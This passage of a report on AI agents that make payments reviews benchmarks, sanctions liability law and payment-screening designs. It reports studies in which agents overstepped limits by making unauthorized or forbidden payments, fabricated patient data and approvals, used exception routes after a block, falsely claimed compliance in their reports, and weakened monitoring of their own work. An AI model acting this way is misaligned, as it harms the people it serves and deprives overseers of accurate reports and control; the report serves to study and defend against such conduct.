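A single payment can have several of these causes. For example, a manager might lie to the agent about an approval, and the agent might then repeat the lie in its report.

### How often deception works

In *FinVault*, Yang, Li and colleagues (2026) built 31 simulated financial workplaces in which an agent could change a database. They defined 107 weaknesses, such as sending money despite a sanctions match, and tried eight kinds of attack on each, for 856 attack cases. They added 107 harmless requests to measure false alarms. They scored the agent on what it did to the database, so an agent that wrote a cautious reply but still sent the money failed.

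| Measure | Most resistant model | Least resistant model |
|---|---|---|
| Attacks that succeeded in compliance and AML scenarios | 11.5% (Claude Haiku 4.5) | 52.1% (Qwen3-Max) |
| Attacks that succeeded in payment and settlement scenarios | 6.2% (Claude Sonnet 4.5) | 41.1% (Qwen3-Max and Qwen3-235B) |
| Attacks that succeeded in all scenarios | 6.7% (Claude Haiku 4.5) | 50.0% (Qwen3-Max) |
| Weaknesses that at least one attack exploited | 20.6% (Claude Sonnet 4.5) | 86.0% (Qwen3-Max) |

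The last row matters most when a user can keep trying, perhaps from several accounts. Claude Haiku 4.5 resisted more than 93 percent of individual attacks, but for 26 percent of the weaknesses, at least one of the eight attacks succeeded. If the attacks were independent and each had a 6.7 percent chance of success, that figure would have been about 43 percent. The successes were therefore concentrated on certain weaknesses, which a deployer might be able to find and fix.

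In one workplace, the agent reviews international bank transfers. The weaknesses include paying despite a sanctions match, splitting $50,000 into ten transfers of $5,000 to avoid a report, and removing the sender's details from the payment message. The bank employees also removed these details, but here a user talks the agent into it. In Yang and colleagues' case study of splitting, the attack worked every time. The agent could do this because its tools included a function for splitting transfers and a switch for overriding the sanctions check. The researchers list this workplace under securities, so the AML rates in the table may not apply to it.

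Yang and colleagues also tested three monitoring models. The best caught 61 percent of attacks but also flagged 30 percent of harmless requests. Another flagged a larger share of harmless requests (44 percent) than of attacks (37 percent).

#### Results for newer models

Newer models have superseded all ten that FinVault tested. *APort Vault* (Uchibeke, 2026) tested 14 models, including GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1, by replaying to each one 4,371 attempts from a public contest with $6,500 in prizes. Contestants had tried to make a simulated bank's agent pay a recipient its rules did not permit.

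In the three settings where the rules allowed payments to some recipients but not others, the models alone made 140 forbidden payments in 76,842 trials, or about 1 in 550. Attacks that worked on one model seldom worked on others. Of 2,809 attacks, 73 succeeded against at least one model, and only one succeeded against as many as five.

In the strictest of the three settings, these models still ordered a payment in 79 percent of trials, almost always to the one permitted recipient. Paying that recipient is safe only as long as it belongs on the permitted list.

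In a separate setting, the agent had no permission to pay anyone, but it was instructed to call the transfer tool and told that a guard would intercept the payment. With no guard in place, 24 percent of trials ended in a payment. Uchibeke doesn't count this as successful deception, since the agent was instructed to make the call. The result still suggests that telling an agent the bank will catch any mistake is risky.

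A determined user would probably succeed more often than 1 in 550 times. The contestants wrote their messages for a different live agent, and they couldn't adapt them to a new model's answers when the messages were replayed. Uchibeke's company also sells the kind of payment check that the study compared with the models alone.

*FraudBench* (Pai and Xian, 2026) tested four bank agents against a simulated caller that changed tactics during the conversation. Each agent had 17 tools and could search 698 internal policy documents. The agents handled between 49 and 65 percent of 107 attacks securely. Cases involving money mules, people who move illicit money through their own accounts, were among the most common failures. This category includes structuring.

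Some of these attacks depend on what the caller said earlier. A caller might admit that the money is another company's payroll and later ask for an ordinary transfer between their own accounts. The transfer looks fine to an agent that considers only the latest request.

The two studies' results differ partly because they scored agents differently. Uchibeke counted only payments to forbidden recipients, while Pai and Xian also failed an agent that leaked customer data, missed the warning sign or gave the wrong reason for referring the case to a person. Pai and Xian's agents also had a harder job, since they had to find the right rule and apply it to a whole conversation. Uchibeke's rule was mostly a short list of names. In sanctions work, checking a name against a list is like Uchibeke's test, while deciding whether a new distributor is a front is closer to Pai and Xian's. Each of Pai and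 Xian's agents attempted each task only once, so small differences between agents mean little.

### Stating a rule and then breaking it

An agent can also make a forbidden payment because it never received the rule or failed to apply it. *ReguSim* (Luo, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) used simulated share trading to test whether agents apply rules they have been given. Each agent started with $100,000 and made three decisions a day for ten days. Its instructions described the market's rules, such as a ban on selling shares on the day they were bought, and software rejected any order that broke them.

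An agent can state a rule and break it in the same answer. DeepSeek V4 Pro, an older model, wrote that a share had risen 15.4 percent, "far exceeding the 10% daily band", and then ordered a sale at that price, $118.10. The highest permitted price was $112.53, but the model wrote that the order complied with all the rules.

Newer models also submitted orders that the software rejected. The last column is calculated from the other two, because the published averages count a session with no orders as having no rejections.

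| Model | Orders rejected, average of all sessions | Sessions with no orders | Orders rejected, average of sessions with orders |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 8.9% | 42.5% | 15% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 11.5% | 10.7% | 13% |
| Kimi K3 | 18.9% | 17.2% | 23% |

GPT-6 Astra had the lowest overall average largely because it often didn't trade. Some orders, especially Kimi K3's, were rejected for a lack of cash or shares, but most rejected orders broke a market rule. The agents' instructions also left out a few facts, such as how many shares they had bought that day, but this doesn't seem to explain most of the errors. In a smaller comparison, giving agents the full details barely changed the rates, which were about 8 percent for GPT-6 Astra and 12 percent for Claude Fable 5.1.

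The style of the instructions was more strongly associated with errors. When told to be aggressive and take calculated risks, GPT-6 Astra agents had 14.6 percent of their orders rejected and Kimi K3 agents had 28.8 percent rejected. When told to be conservative, they had 3.2 and 9.0 percent rejected, though they also traded far less.

Luo and colleagues did not test sanctions or payments, but a purchasing agent could make a similar mistake by correctly stating OFAC's 50 percent rule and then paying a company in which two blocked persons each own 25 percent.

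None of these studies measured how often an agent pays a blocked party because nobody gave it the rule or a current list.

### Breaking a rule to meet a target

In other experiments, the agent had a target it could not meet honestly, and nobody asked it to break a rule. *A Benchmark for Evaluating Outcome-Driven Constraint Violations in Autonomous AI Agents* (Li, Fung and colleagues, 2025) contains 40 such scenarios. In one, an agent had to invite at least 50 eligible patients to a clinical trial, but only 30 of the 55 on file qualified. Minimax-M2.7 labeled the other 25 patients' test results as data entry errors, without evidence, and replaced them with results that qualified.

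Each scenario came in two versions, one that told the agent to make sure it reached the target and one that only described what was at stake. Across both, the share of runs with deliberate violations ranged from zero for Claude Opus 4.7 to 62.8 percent for Grok 4.20, and nine of the 12 models were at 25 percent or more. Grok 4.20 still broke rules in 56.4 percent of runs when the instructions only described the stakes. With 40 scenarios, Claude Opus 4.7's true failure rate could be as high as 8.8 percent.

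Newer models were not always safer. The newer model broke rules less often in five of the nine product families Li and colleagues compared, but GPT-5.5 broke rules in 21.2 percent of runs, up from 6.3 percent for GPT-5.1.

The models could often recognize the problem afterwards. When asked separately to judge its own 17 bad runs, GPT-5.5 rated 14 of them unethical. So a deployer can't assume that an agent which answers a compliance quiz correctly will follow the rule during a task. Only four of the 40 scenarios involved finance, and AI models did all the scoring.

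*When Helpful Agents Cause Financial Harm* (Ling, Han and Wang, 2026) compared the same decisions under different kinds of pressure, using 828 cases from jobs such as managing investments, setting wages and pricing goods. In some cases the user asked the agent to break a rule, in others a manager or client pressed it to, and in others it had only a performance target. With only the target, eight models broke rules in 10.1 to 29.5 percent of the actions they took.

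The contrast was sharpest for a limit on how much of a portfolio the agent could put into a single asset. All eight models refused every time a user asked them to exceed the limit, so they would have passed a test that used only such requests. But when they had only a target for returns, two models exceeded the limit in 92 and 94 percent of cases, and two more did so in over 30 percent.

Raising the target also led agents that had stayed within the limit to break it. In a 30-period version, Ling and colleagues raised the return target every ten periods. No model broke the limit in the first ten periods. Once the target exceeded what a permitted trade could achieve, the average violation rate rose to 87.5 percent. Matching agents whose target stayed the same never broke the limit. For a purchasing agent, the equivalent might be a savings target that only a sanctioned supplier's prices could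 meet.

A goal alone doesn't always lead to misconduct. *CoffeeBench* (2026), which simulates a coffee market, found none among agents that maximized their income without a fixed target. Most of the models in the other two studies are at least a generation old, so current agents may misbehave at different rates.

### Trying again after a block

*Unfinished-Bench* (Lee, Hwang and colleagues, 2026) is the closest test to the situation of a purchasing agent whose request is refused. It gave 12 open models office tasks that they could complete only by breaking a rule. In the 14 scenarios about money, completing the task meant making a payment or changing a financial record without a required approval or check. Nobody was available to approve an exception, so the correct response was to stop and report that the task was unfinished.

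The researchers varied where the rule appeared and how strongly the software pushed the agent to finish. In the persistent version, the agent had instructions to see the task through. If it stopped early, it got an automated message to keep going, up to six times.

| Where the rule appeared | Unauthorized transactions, ordinary instructions | Unauthorized transactions, persistent version |
|---|---|---|
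| In an internal document | 27.7% | 35.7% |
| In the user's request | 0.9% | 3.3% |

The location of the rule affected the rate of unauthorized transactions more than persistence did. The rate was higher when the rule was in a document, as it would be at a company that keeps its sanctions policy in a shared folder and gives its agent only a shopping list. The rate also varied widely by model. With the rule in a document, gpt-oss-120b made unauthorized transactions in 61 percent of runs, rising to 93 percent in the persistent version, while GLM 5.3 made none in either version.

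Few of these violations happened because the agent did not know the rule. In 98.3 percent of the violations of document rules, across all kinds of task in the persistent version, the rule had appeared on the agent's screen before the agent first used a work tool. In 87 of a sample of 98 such violations, the agent had written the rule down in its reasoning before acting.

In one task, a research grant payment needed two signatures but had only one. The model, Gemma 4 12B, tried to sign in another employee's name, and the software rejected the attempt. The model then stopped and reported that the payment was waiting for a signature. After two automated messages to keep going, it released the money through an option meant for payments that a bank had returned, although it had just noted in its reasoning that the option was only for such payments. When the user's request stated the same rule,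 the model did not pay, even after six messages to keep going.

Across all tasks, half of the violations that occurred only in the persistent version came before any automated message, when the agent had only its initial instructions to carry out, so the messages were not the only cause. In a sample of 178 of these violations, the most common route was to use an emergency or exception option after the normal one had failed.

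Lee and colleagues tested no proprietary models, and their agents could not ask a colleague for help, though a deployer could give its agent that option. Still, the results suggest that an agent with another card, account or wallet may keep trying after the bank refuses a payment.

### What agents report afterwards

The bank employees hid names from a filter before the payment. Agents in these tests more often misled the people they worked for after the fact. Using another AI model as the judge, Lee and colleagues classified the final reports from the same 178 violations, which covered all kinds of office task:

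| What the final report contained | Reports |
|---|---|
| A false claim that the agent had complied | 60 |
| A description of the action that did not call it a violation | 49 |
| An admission, with a justification | 43 |
| A plain admission | 24 |
| No mention of the violation | 2 |

Only 67 of the reports, or 38 percent, disclosed the violation. In the grant payment case, for example, Gemma 4 12B's report described its method "as per the documentation", although the documentation ruled that method out.

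An agent may misreport its work deliberately or because it has lost track of an earlier step, and a reader of the report can't easily tell which. Either way, the report misleads a deployer that relies on it to decide whether to investigate.

Some agents also falsified records to get past a control, which is closer to what the bank employees did. In one of Lee and colleagues' tasks, a regulatory filing still needed the finance chief's signature. The model Muse Glimmer 30B added a false note that the finance chief had approved it by email, submitted the filing and reported the approval as fact. The clinical trial agent that rewrote test results did something similar. Neither case involved a payment, but an agent that can edit the name or purpose field of a payment order would have the same opportunity. OpenAI disclosed in October 2026 that, outside such tests, some of its agents had taken routine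 instructions as permission to weaken the monitoring of their own work.

An agent's explanation can also mislead another AI model that reviews its work. Luo and colleagues had Claude Fable 5.1 review 128 trading orders that the software had rejected. Given only the rules, the order and the account details, it wrongly approved 8. It approved 19 when it also saw the trader's explanation, but only 2 when the researchers also told it to check each claim against the account details. The explanation had no clear effect on the other three reviewing models.

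## Who is liable when an agent pays a blocked party?

Under US sanctions law, the deployer would probably be liable for a civil penalty, even if a seller deceived the agent or the agent ignored its instructions. Fault mainly affects the size of the penalty and whether prosecutors can bring a criminal case. No known OFAC penalty has involved an AI agent, and OFAC doesn't appear to have published guidance on agents, so this answer is based on general rules and lawyers' forecasts.

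### Civil penalties and crimes

OFAC can penalize a company that didn't know it was dealing with a blocked person, as Subject to Inquiry's *OFAC details sanctions compliance expectations for the stablecoin industry* (2026) explains. If the Ohio machine shop's agent pays a blocked distributor $4,000, the shop can't escape liability by showing that it told the agent to obey sanctions law. The shop can't shift liability to the agent either. US courts can't order software to pay damages, so a user, developer, operator or other legal person has to answer for the payment, according to an analysis by the law firm Gamma Law cited in PYMNTS's *AI Agents Can Move Money, But They Can’t Pay for Their Mistakes* (2026).

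Ordinary businesses can face large penalties. In February 2026, IMG Academy, a Florida boarding school, agreed to pay $1.72 million over routine tuition payments involving sanctioned people, according to National Law Review's *Narco Traffickers in the Classroom—and Whistleblowers at the Gate* (2026).

Violating the main US sanctions statute is a crime only if the violation is willful, which generally means that the defendant knew the conduct was unlawful. The maximum sentence is 20 years in prison. Prosecutors can also rely on willful blindness. The Supreme Court defined this in *Global-Tech Appliances v. SEB* (2011), a patent case, as believing that a fact is highly probable and deliberately avoiding confirmation of it, a standard that recklessness does not meet.

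Enzer and colleagues, lawyers at Cahill Gordon & Reindel, think a deployer could meet this test if it knew its agent dealt with poorly vetted sellers and deliberately avoided screening them. A shop owner who switched off screening because it kept finding blocked sellers might meet it, but one who never thought about sanctions would not.

The agent's log could make such a case harder to judge. In experiments, agents have written down a rule and then broken it. If an employee did this, it would be strong evidence of intent. The law is unsettled on whether a court would treat an agent's written reasoning as its deployer's knowledge.

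### Britain and the European Union

Britain has had a similar civil rule since June 15, 2022. OFSI, the UK sanctions office, must still show that a breach probably happened, but it no longer has to show that the company knew or had reasonable cause to suspect it. The new rule applied to Bank of Scotland's payments in 2023.

Criminal liability in Britain still depends on what the deployer knew or had "reasonable cause to suspect." A careless deployer is therefore at greater risk of committing a crime there than in the United States, where prosecutors have to prove willfulness.

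The EU is more lenient toward honest mistakes. Its main asset-freezing regulation on Ukraine protects a company from liability if it did not know, and had no reasonable cause to suspect, that it was breaking the rules. Member states set and enforce the penalties, but a 2024 directive requires them to make intentional violations a crime, and seriously negligent ones if they involve military or dual-use goods. Member states may exempt violations worth less than €10,000.

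For a company that uses an agent, the EU's protection may be weaker than it appears. If the agent read a page that gave a Crimean address for the seller, the company arguably had reasonable cause to suspect a problem, even if no employee saw the page.

### How OFAC sets a penalty

OFAC's enforcement guidelines start with a base penalty that depends on whether the case is egregious and whether the company voluntarily disclosed the violation. The table applies the guidelines to the shop's $4,000 payment, using the 2025 legal maximum of $377,700 per violation. If twice the transaction's value is more than $377,700, that amount is the maximum instead.

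| Type of case | Voluntarily disclosed | Not voluntarily disclosed |
|---|---|---|
| Not egregious | $2,000 (half the payment) | $10,000 (set by a schedule) |
| Egregious | $188,850 (half the maximum) | $377,700 (the maximum) |

OFAC decides whether a case is egregious mainly by looking at whether the company acted willfully or recklessly, what its managers knew, how much harm it did to the sanctions program, and how large and sophisticated the company is. OFAC then adjusts the base amount. It generally reduces the amount by 25 to 40 percent for substantial cooperation in cases the company did not disclose, and can reduce it by up to 25 percent for a first violation.

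Mr. Sanctions' *Bank of America, N.A. Settles with OFAC for $11,662,930* (2026) reports that OFAC considered the case non-egregious and found that the bank had voluntarily disclosed 62 of the 475 apparent violations. In its calculation, OFAC counted half the transaction's value for each disclosed violation and used the schedule for each of the other 413.

Disclosure can make a large difference. The bank disclosed 26 payments for a blocked ship management company, worth $146,543 in total, and half of that is about $73,000. If the bank had not disclosed them, the amount under the schedule would have been $260,000, assuming each payment was worth the average of $5,636.

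Bank of America got no reduction from the base amount for fixing its systems or cooperating. It had given OFAC incomplete information piecemeal, sometimes over a long period, which slowed the investigation. It still paid far less than the legal maximum for its 475 violations, which was at least $179 million.

A company's knowledge can matter more than how much money it moved. In its 2014 settlement with Bank of America, OFAC treated violations caused by a single filter fault as non-egregious if they occurred before October 6, 2006, and later ones as egregious, because it had no evidence that staff knew of the fault before that date. But knowledge doesn't guarantee an egregious finding. OFAC treated the 2026 case as non-egregious even though the bank had known about its routing problem for years.

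Ignoring a warning can be expensive. ABA Banking Journal (2025) reports a $7.1 million penalty against Gracetown, a New York property manager, over 24 payments totaling $31,250 for a company owned by the sanctioned Russian oligarch Oleg Deripaska. OFAC had warned Gracetown against such dealings. Under the schedule for ordinary cases, the penalty would have been at most $240,000, although the actual penalty also covered a failure to report blocked assets for more than 45 months.

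An agent's deployer may find it hard to earn the discount for voluntary disclosure. A report doesn't count as voluntary if another firm blocked the payment and had to report it to OFAC. If the shop's bank stops the $4,000, the shop has probably lost the discount before it learns of the problem. A report also doesn't count if OFAC already knows of a substantially similar violation, as happened to Bank of America in the 2014 case. An agent may pay the same blocked seller many times, so the deployer could lose the discount on all the payments after a bank reports one of them.

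### Who else might be liable

In their July 2026 analysis, Enzer and colleagues expect the authorities to look at control, knowledge and benefit. Control covers who funded the wallet, set the agent's permissions, signed the transaction and could have stopped it. Knowledge covers who had, or could have had, screening results and other warning signs. Benefit covers who gained from the payment or from using the agent. The table applies their view to a shop that pays its distributor in stablecoins.

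| Party | What could expose it to liability | What it could do about the shop's payment |
|---|---|---|
| Deployer | Funding the wallet, setting goals or limits, or benefiting | Check the seller before the agent orders |
| Wallet provider | Holding funds, signing transactions, applying payment rules or failing to screen | Refuse to sign a transfer to a listed address |
| Stablecoin issuer | Being able to freeze or destroy tokens or blacklist addresses | Freeze the tokens, if it learns who holds them |
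| Protocol operator | Keeping control over transactions | Stop the transfer, unless the code is beyond anyone's control |

Practitioners whose firm advises companies on such risks, two of them former federal prosecutors, forecast that the deployer will be first in line for liability. OFAC has not adopted control, knowledge and benefit as a legal test for agents. A company that gained nothing from a payment can still violate sanctions, so benefit is probably more useful for predicting whom OFAC will pursue than for deciding who broke the law.

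Bank of America's settlement supports the forecast about deployers, because the bank had to pay even for violations that began with an outside vendor's data. A deployer should therefore not expect OFAC to excuse a payment because a supplier's model or data was at fault.

Some evidence also suggests that wallet providers could be liable. According to DLA Piper (2026), a recent OFAC case suggests that sanctions duties can cover customer support and technical settings even at a company that does not process digital-asset transactions itself. Support staff in that case had repeatedly recommended virtual private networks to get around location blocks, which is much more active help than supplying a wallet to a shop whose agent later pays a blocked party by mistake.

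Enzer and colleagues don't rank the company that trained the model separately. That company may not control the money or know anything about the seller, yet its training affects whether the agent gives up after a refusal. A contract might let a deployer recover some of a penalty from a model or wallet supplier, and the lawyers recommend such clauses. But the contract wouldn't stop OFAC from penalizing the deployer, and a small machine shop has little power to negotiate one.

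### New duties for stablecoin issuers

The GENIUS Act, a US stablecoin law enacted in July 2025, requires approved issuers to maintain an effective sanctions compliance program. They must also be able to block, freeze and reject illegal transactions, and to obey lawful orders to seize or destroy tokens, according to FinCEN and OFAC's *Permitted Payment Stablecoin Issuer Anti-Money Laundering/Countering the Financing of Terrorism Program* (2026).

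FinCEN and OFAC proposed detailed rules in April 2026. Baker McKenzie's *US Treasury Department proposes rule to implement GENIUS Act’s anti-money laundering* (2026) notes that this would be the first time OFAC has required a category of companies to run a sanctions program. An issuer could then be penalized for a weak program even if no blocked person had used its tokens. The Ohio shop has no such duty, so it breaks the law if it pays a blocked person, but not by failing to screen.

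Regulators missed the GENIUS Act's July 2026 deadline for final rules, according to The Block's *US regulators miss GENIUS Act's one-year deadline for final stablecoin rules* (2026), but the act still takes effect on January 18, 2027. *OCC Issues Final Rule Implementing GENIUS Act Stablecoin Framework* (2026) reports that the OCC's final rule, issued in October, left sanctions to a separate rulemaking. That rulemaking appears to have been unfinished in early December. The proposed program rules would start 12 months after final publication, according to Arnold & Porter's *Implementing the GENIUS Act*, so they could not apply before December 2027. The ordinary ban on dealing with blocked persons already applies to US issuers.

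An issuer may be able to stop a payment without knowing that it should. *Treasury, agencies propose KYC rule for stablecoin issuers* (Sanneh, 2026) reports that a June proposal would require issuers to identify only their direct customers, because the agencies considered checks on every holder unfeasible. If the shop bought its tokens on an exchange and sent them to the distributor, the issuer might not have to identify either of them. *Treasury stablecoin proposal casts broad compliance net* (Sanneh, 2026) reports that an August proposal would extend liability under the act to exchanges.

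### The EU's rule on human intervention

Article 76(5) of the EU's new anti-money-laundering regulation, which applies from July 2027, lets banks and other covered firms use automated processes, including AI, to make decisions about customers. But decisions to accept, refuse or keep a customer, or to increase or reduce the checks on one, must be "subject to meaningful human intervention", as Huyut explains. The customer can also ask for an explanation and challenge the decision. The same conditions apply to a one-off transaction for someone who isn't a regular customer.

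A bank could still let a model gather evidence and recommend closing an account, but a person would need the power to correct the decision. Approving hundreds of recommendations an hour without opening the files would probably not satisfy the rule. The article does not expressly require a person to approve every payment for an existing customer, and it does not cover a machine shop buying a bearing. It also does not shift liability for a sanctions violation from the bank to the reviewer or the model's developer.

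### Does strict liability deter mistakes by software?

A penalty has to work by deterring the people who deploy an agent, because software can't be deterred. In a standard economic argument that Steven Shavell set out in 1980, strict liability makes a company consider how often it does something risky as well as how carefully. Under a negligence rule, the shop could check sellers reasonably well and then let its agent buy from thousands of strangers, whereas strict liability makes it weigh the risk of each additional one. Strict liability also means OFAC doesn't have to prove what happened inside a model, which would be difficult even with a full log.

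The argument for strict liability is strongest for errors that a deployer can cheaply prevent, such as using an old list or failing to screen a stablecoin wallet. Even for these errors, the ordinary penalty may be too small to deter. Suppose a company's agent pays 10,000 new sellers $4,000 each in a year, one of them is blocked, and OFAC learns of one such payment in 20. If the company doesn't report the payment itself, the expected penalty is $500 a year in an ordinary case and about $18,900 in an egregious one. A $3,000-a-year screening service is then worth buying only if going without it could make the case egregious. Much of the deterrence therefore comes from the higher penalties for recklessness, not from strict liability alone.

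Penalties also deter less when a company has little to lose. ShapeShift, a digital asset exchange, settled 17,183 apparent violations for $750,000, or about $44 each, DLA Piper reports. The exchange was already defunct, according to ABA Banking Journal's *Recent news from Treasury’s Office of Foreign Assets Control* (2025). A thinly funded company set up to run purchasing agents would also have little to lose.

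The deployer is also liable for some errors that someone else is better placed to prevent. The shop can't see every bank on a payment's route and may not be able to spot a well-disguised front company. It can't retrain a model that keeps trying other ways to pay, though it can choose a different model. In tests of office agents, some models never made an unauthorized transaction, while others often did. Holding deployers liable could therefore push developers to improve their models, but only if buyers can compare how often models make such transactions before choosing one.

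Strict liability also gives deployers no reason to care about false positives. A shop that drops an innocent seller loses almost nothing if another seller has the same bearing. The cheapest way to reduce the risk of liability may be to buy only from large, familiar companies, which would cost honest new distributors sales.

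## How should screening be built into an agent that pays?

A deployer should put the decisive check in separate software that every payment must pass through, after the agent has chosen a payee and before anyone signs the order. The agent can still gather evidence about sellers, but it should not be able to move money without the check. Few current systems work like this. Most agent payment schemes verify that the agent has permission to spend, but among those described below, only the stablecoin services compare the payee with a sanctions list.

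### What a check can see at each layer

Davidovic and Tourpe divide an agent's payment into three layers: intent, authorization and settlement. The agent interprets what the user wants and turns it into payment tasks. A person or program authorizes a particular payment, and then the money moves.

| Layer | What a check can see | What limits it |
|---|---|---|
| Intent | The seller's website and emails, the price, the agent's reasons | The seller wrote some of the text, and the final order may name someone else |
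| Authorization | The final payee, account and amount, plus the deployer's own records | The deployer may not know every bank on the route |
| Settlement | The banks or wallet addresses that handle the money | The money may already be frozen or gone |

A check at the intent layer takes little effort. If the Ohio shop's software removes blocked distributors from the search results, the agent never spends time negotiating with one. But the agent may later pay a different company from the one it looked up, so the main decision belongs at the authorization layer, where the order is final and the shop hasn't paid yet. Banks and wallet services can then catch some of what the shop missed.

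Davidovic and Tourpe see a tension between AI models, whose answers can vary, and authorization rules, which must be deterministic. A seller that fails a sanctions check should fail again when the agent rewords its request. A model can help judge whether two names match, but ordinary code should store the result and apply the rule to it.

### Why an instruction to the agent is weaker

The simplest safeguard is a line in the agent's instructions that forbids payments to sanctioned parties. In the experiments described earlier, agents broke such rules under pressure or after a user lied to them, even when they had just written the rule down.

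Giving the agent a screening tool improves its information, but the agent still decides whether and how to use the tool. It can skip the check, or it can screen one name and pay another, for example by checking the distributor's trading name and then sending the money to a different company's account.

*SoK* (Mao, Wang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of security in agentic commerce, recommends separating "cognition from custody", so that the model that decides what to buy never holds the means to pay. In the shop's case, the agent would send a proposed order to a signing service. The service would read the payee and account from the order itself, check them, and sign or refuse. If a seller talked the agent into a prohibited payment, the agent could only propose it, and the service could still refuse. The survey rates checking proposed actions against a policy before they happen as the most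 robust single defense for an agent's decisions, although it adds delay. This rating is a judgment based on 142 papers, protocol documents and reports. Mao and colleagues did not test the defenses themselves.

Privy, which supplies digital wallets to app developers, describes a working check of this kind in *Sanctions screening for x402 payments*. When an app requests a signature, Privy's software reads the recipient's address from the request and blocks the signature if the address is on the developer's blocklist. Privy treats any check inside the app as advisory, because someone can modify the app or bypass it.

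A check that the agent can't skip can still fail without anyone noticing, and Privy's guide is unusually frank about how:

- If someone deletes the list, the rule stops matching anything and payments to listed addresses go through.
- One type of transfer treats capital and lowercase letters as different, so a listed address written the other way passes.
- On the Solana blockchain, a payment names the recipient's token account instead of the owner's wallet address, so a list of wallet addresses would miss it.
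- A wallet that a developer creates without the policy has no check at all.

The order of the rules can matter too. Coinbase's *Verify payment* documentation includes a sample policy whose first rule accepts any transfer of up to one ether, a cryptocurrency unit. Coinbase's software stops at the first rule that applies. If a developer added a ban on listed addresses below that rule, the software would never check transfers of up to one ether against the ban, and a user could evade the ban by splitting a larger payment. Privy's software avoids this problem because a refusal overrides any approval, whatever the order.

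The deployer also has to control who can edit the list. If a developer assigns the list an owner, Privy requires that owner's signature for changes. Otherwise, the app's own password is enough to change it, and an agent with access to that password could remove an address from the list and then pay it.

### What current systems check

#### Mandates in the Agent Payments Protocol

Google's Agent Payments Protocol (AP2) relies on mandates, signed records of what an agent may buy and how it may pay. The shop's owner could sign a mandate that lets the agent spend up to $4,000 on a bearing at any of three named distributors. After choosing a distributor, the agent uses its own key to sign a second mandate for the exact order. The company that supplies the payment credentials compares the two mandates before releasing the credentials. The seller checks that the order matches its offer, and the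 seller's payment processor checks that the credentials belong to that order.

AP2's *Agentic Payment Protocol (v0.2)* treats the agent as a potential attacker and requires all of these checks to run in deterministic code. This protects well against an agent that overspends or changes the order, but none of the required checks compares the seller with a sanctions list. If the owner had named a blocked distributor in the mandate, every signature would still be valid.

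The mandate also contains too little information to screen a company properly. AP2's *Payment Mandate* lists a payee's ID, name and, optionally, website. It has no field for the payee's registration number, country, owner or bank account.

Developers can define new constraints, so a mandate could require recent proof that someone has screened the payee. A draft on the website of the IETF, an internet standards body, proposes a vocabulary for constraints on conditions outside the transaction, but it doesn't define any of the constraints in detail.

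#### Screening in x402 stablecoin payments

When an agent pays a website through x402, its wallet signs an authorization that fixes the amount, recipient and expiry time. A company called a facilitator then verifies the signature and submits the transfer. Coinbase, which developed x402, runs a facilitator that screens the payer and recipient against OFAC's lists and other risk signals, first at verification and again at settlement. If Coinbase declines the payment, the buyer keeps the money.

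This protects the shop only if the seller uses Coinbase, because the seller's server connects to the facilitator. The x402 project's FAQ confirms that anyone can run a facilitator, so a blocked seller could choose one that screens nobody or run its own. The shop therefore needs to check the seller in its own wallet before it signs.

Circle, a stablecoin issuer and wallet provider, also detects transactions with OFAC-listed addresses and takes action on any customer wallet that sends to or receives from them, according to its *Compliance requirements*. An agent that pays one listed address could put the shop's whole wallet at risk.

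All of these services screen by address. Coinbase's risk signals may flag some unlisted addresses, but Privy warns that its list misses newly created addresses and money that reaches a sanctioned party through an intermediary. Someone who knows the distributor's legal name and owners has to look those up separately.

#### The card networks' agent schemes

Visa and Mastercard have concentrated on helping sellers recognize honest agents. Visa's *Getting started with Trusted Agent Protocol* explains how a seller uses an agent's public key to verify the agent's signature and confirm that nobody has altered the request. Sellers, or the companies that host their websites, check the signature against Visa's registry of approved agents, according to VentureBeat's *Visa just launched a protocol to secure the AI shopping boom*. The agent learns nothing from these checks about who owns the seller.

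Mastercard also registers and verifies agents before they can pay on its network (Fourez, 2025, *Scaling agentic commerce with trust*). It then gives them tokens that make each transaction traceable. With Google, Mastercard has developed Verifiable Intent, a tamper-resistant record of what the user authorized. *When AI starts buying for you, trust becomes the product* (Fourez, 2026) presents it as evidence for resolving disputes. The record could help the shop prove that its agent exceeded its instructions, but OFAC could still penalize the shop for the payment.

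In June, Mastercard (2026) launched Agent Pay for Machines, a service for rapid, often tiny payments. It gives agents credentials and enforces their spending limits. In Mastercard's example, a coffee shop's agent hires suppliers to build the shop's website and pays them with digital vouchers, which they collect and submit for settlement later. If screening happened only at settlement, a blocked supplier might already have done the work and be owed the money.

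| System | Who checks what | When | Sanctions check on the payee |
|---|---|---|---|
| AP2 | Credential supplier, seller and processor check the agent's authority | Before payment | None required |
| Privy | Wallet service checks the recipient's address | Before signing | Yes, against the list the developer loads |
| Coinbase facilitator | Facilitator checks payer and recipient addresses | At verification and settlement | Yes, if the seller uses it |
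| Visa | Seller checks the agent's signature | Before accepting the order | None described |
| Mastercard | Network checks the agent's identity and limits | Before and during purchases | None described |

The banks behind the cards have their own sanctions duties, so a card payment to a blocked seller could still fail. But the deployer can't count on the agent scheme to stop the payment.

Mao and colleagues compared eight protocols and interfaces and found that none covered all five of the security problems they studied. Under regulatory compliance, they mostly list logs, which help an investigator reconstruct a payment to a blocked party but do not prevent it.

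### Approved-payee lists and blocked-party lists

Screening can let the agent pay anyone who isn't on a blocked-party list or only those on an approved-payee list, and the two lists fail in different situations.

| Situation | Blocked-party list only | Approved-payee list only |
|---|---|---|
| Listed party uses its own name | Stops the payment if the name match works | Stops the payment unless someone approved the party |
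| Blocked party uses a new front company | Allows the payment | Stops the payment until someone approves the front |
| Seller persuades the agent to pay an unlisted stranger | Allows the payment | Stops the payment |
| OFAC lists an existing supplier | Stops the payment once the list updates | Allows the payment until someone rescreens |
| Honest new seller offers the best price | Usually allows the payment | Delays the payment |

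An approved list should contain account numbers or wallet addresses as well as names. Otherwise, the agent could pay an unapproved account under an approved seller's name, as Apple did when a new owner put his own bank details into the SIS account. Account numbers also allow exact comparison, so nobody has to choose a match threshold. Listing approved addresses helps most with stablecoins, because a blocked party can create a new address in seconds, so a list of blocked addresses will always lag behind.

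For a shop with forty regular suppliers, an approved list takes little work, since someone can check them all in a few days. It takes much more for an agent that deals with strangers. At 12 minutes per seller, approving 1,000 new sellers a year would take 200 hours. The delay might cost the shop more than the labor if a machine is idle while someone checks the only distributor with the right bearing in stock.

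A practical compromise is to approve a new seller automatically when all its checks come back clean, and to have a person decide the rest. This gives up some protection, because a well-made front will also pass them. A low spending limit for automatically approved sellers would reduce how much a front could collect before someone looked more closely, but it wouldn't make those payments legal.

### One purchase from search to rescreening

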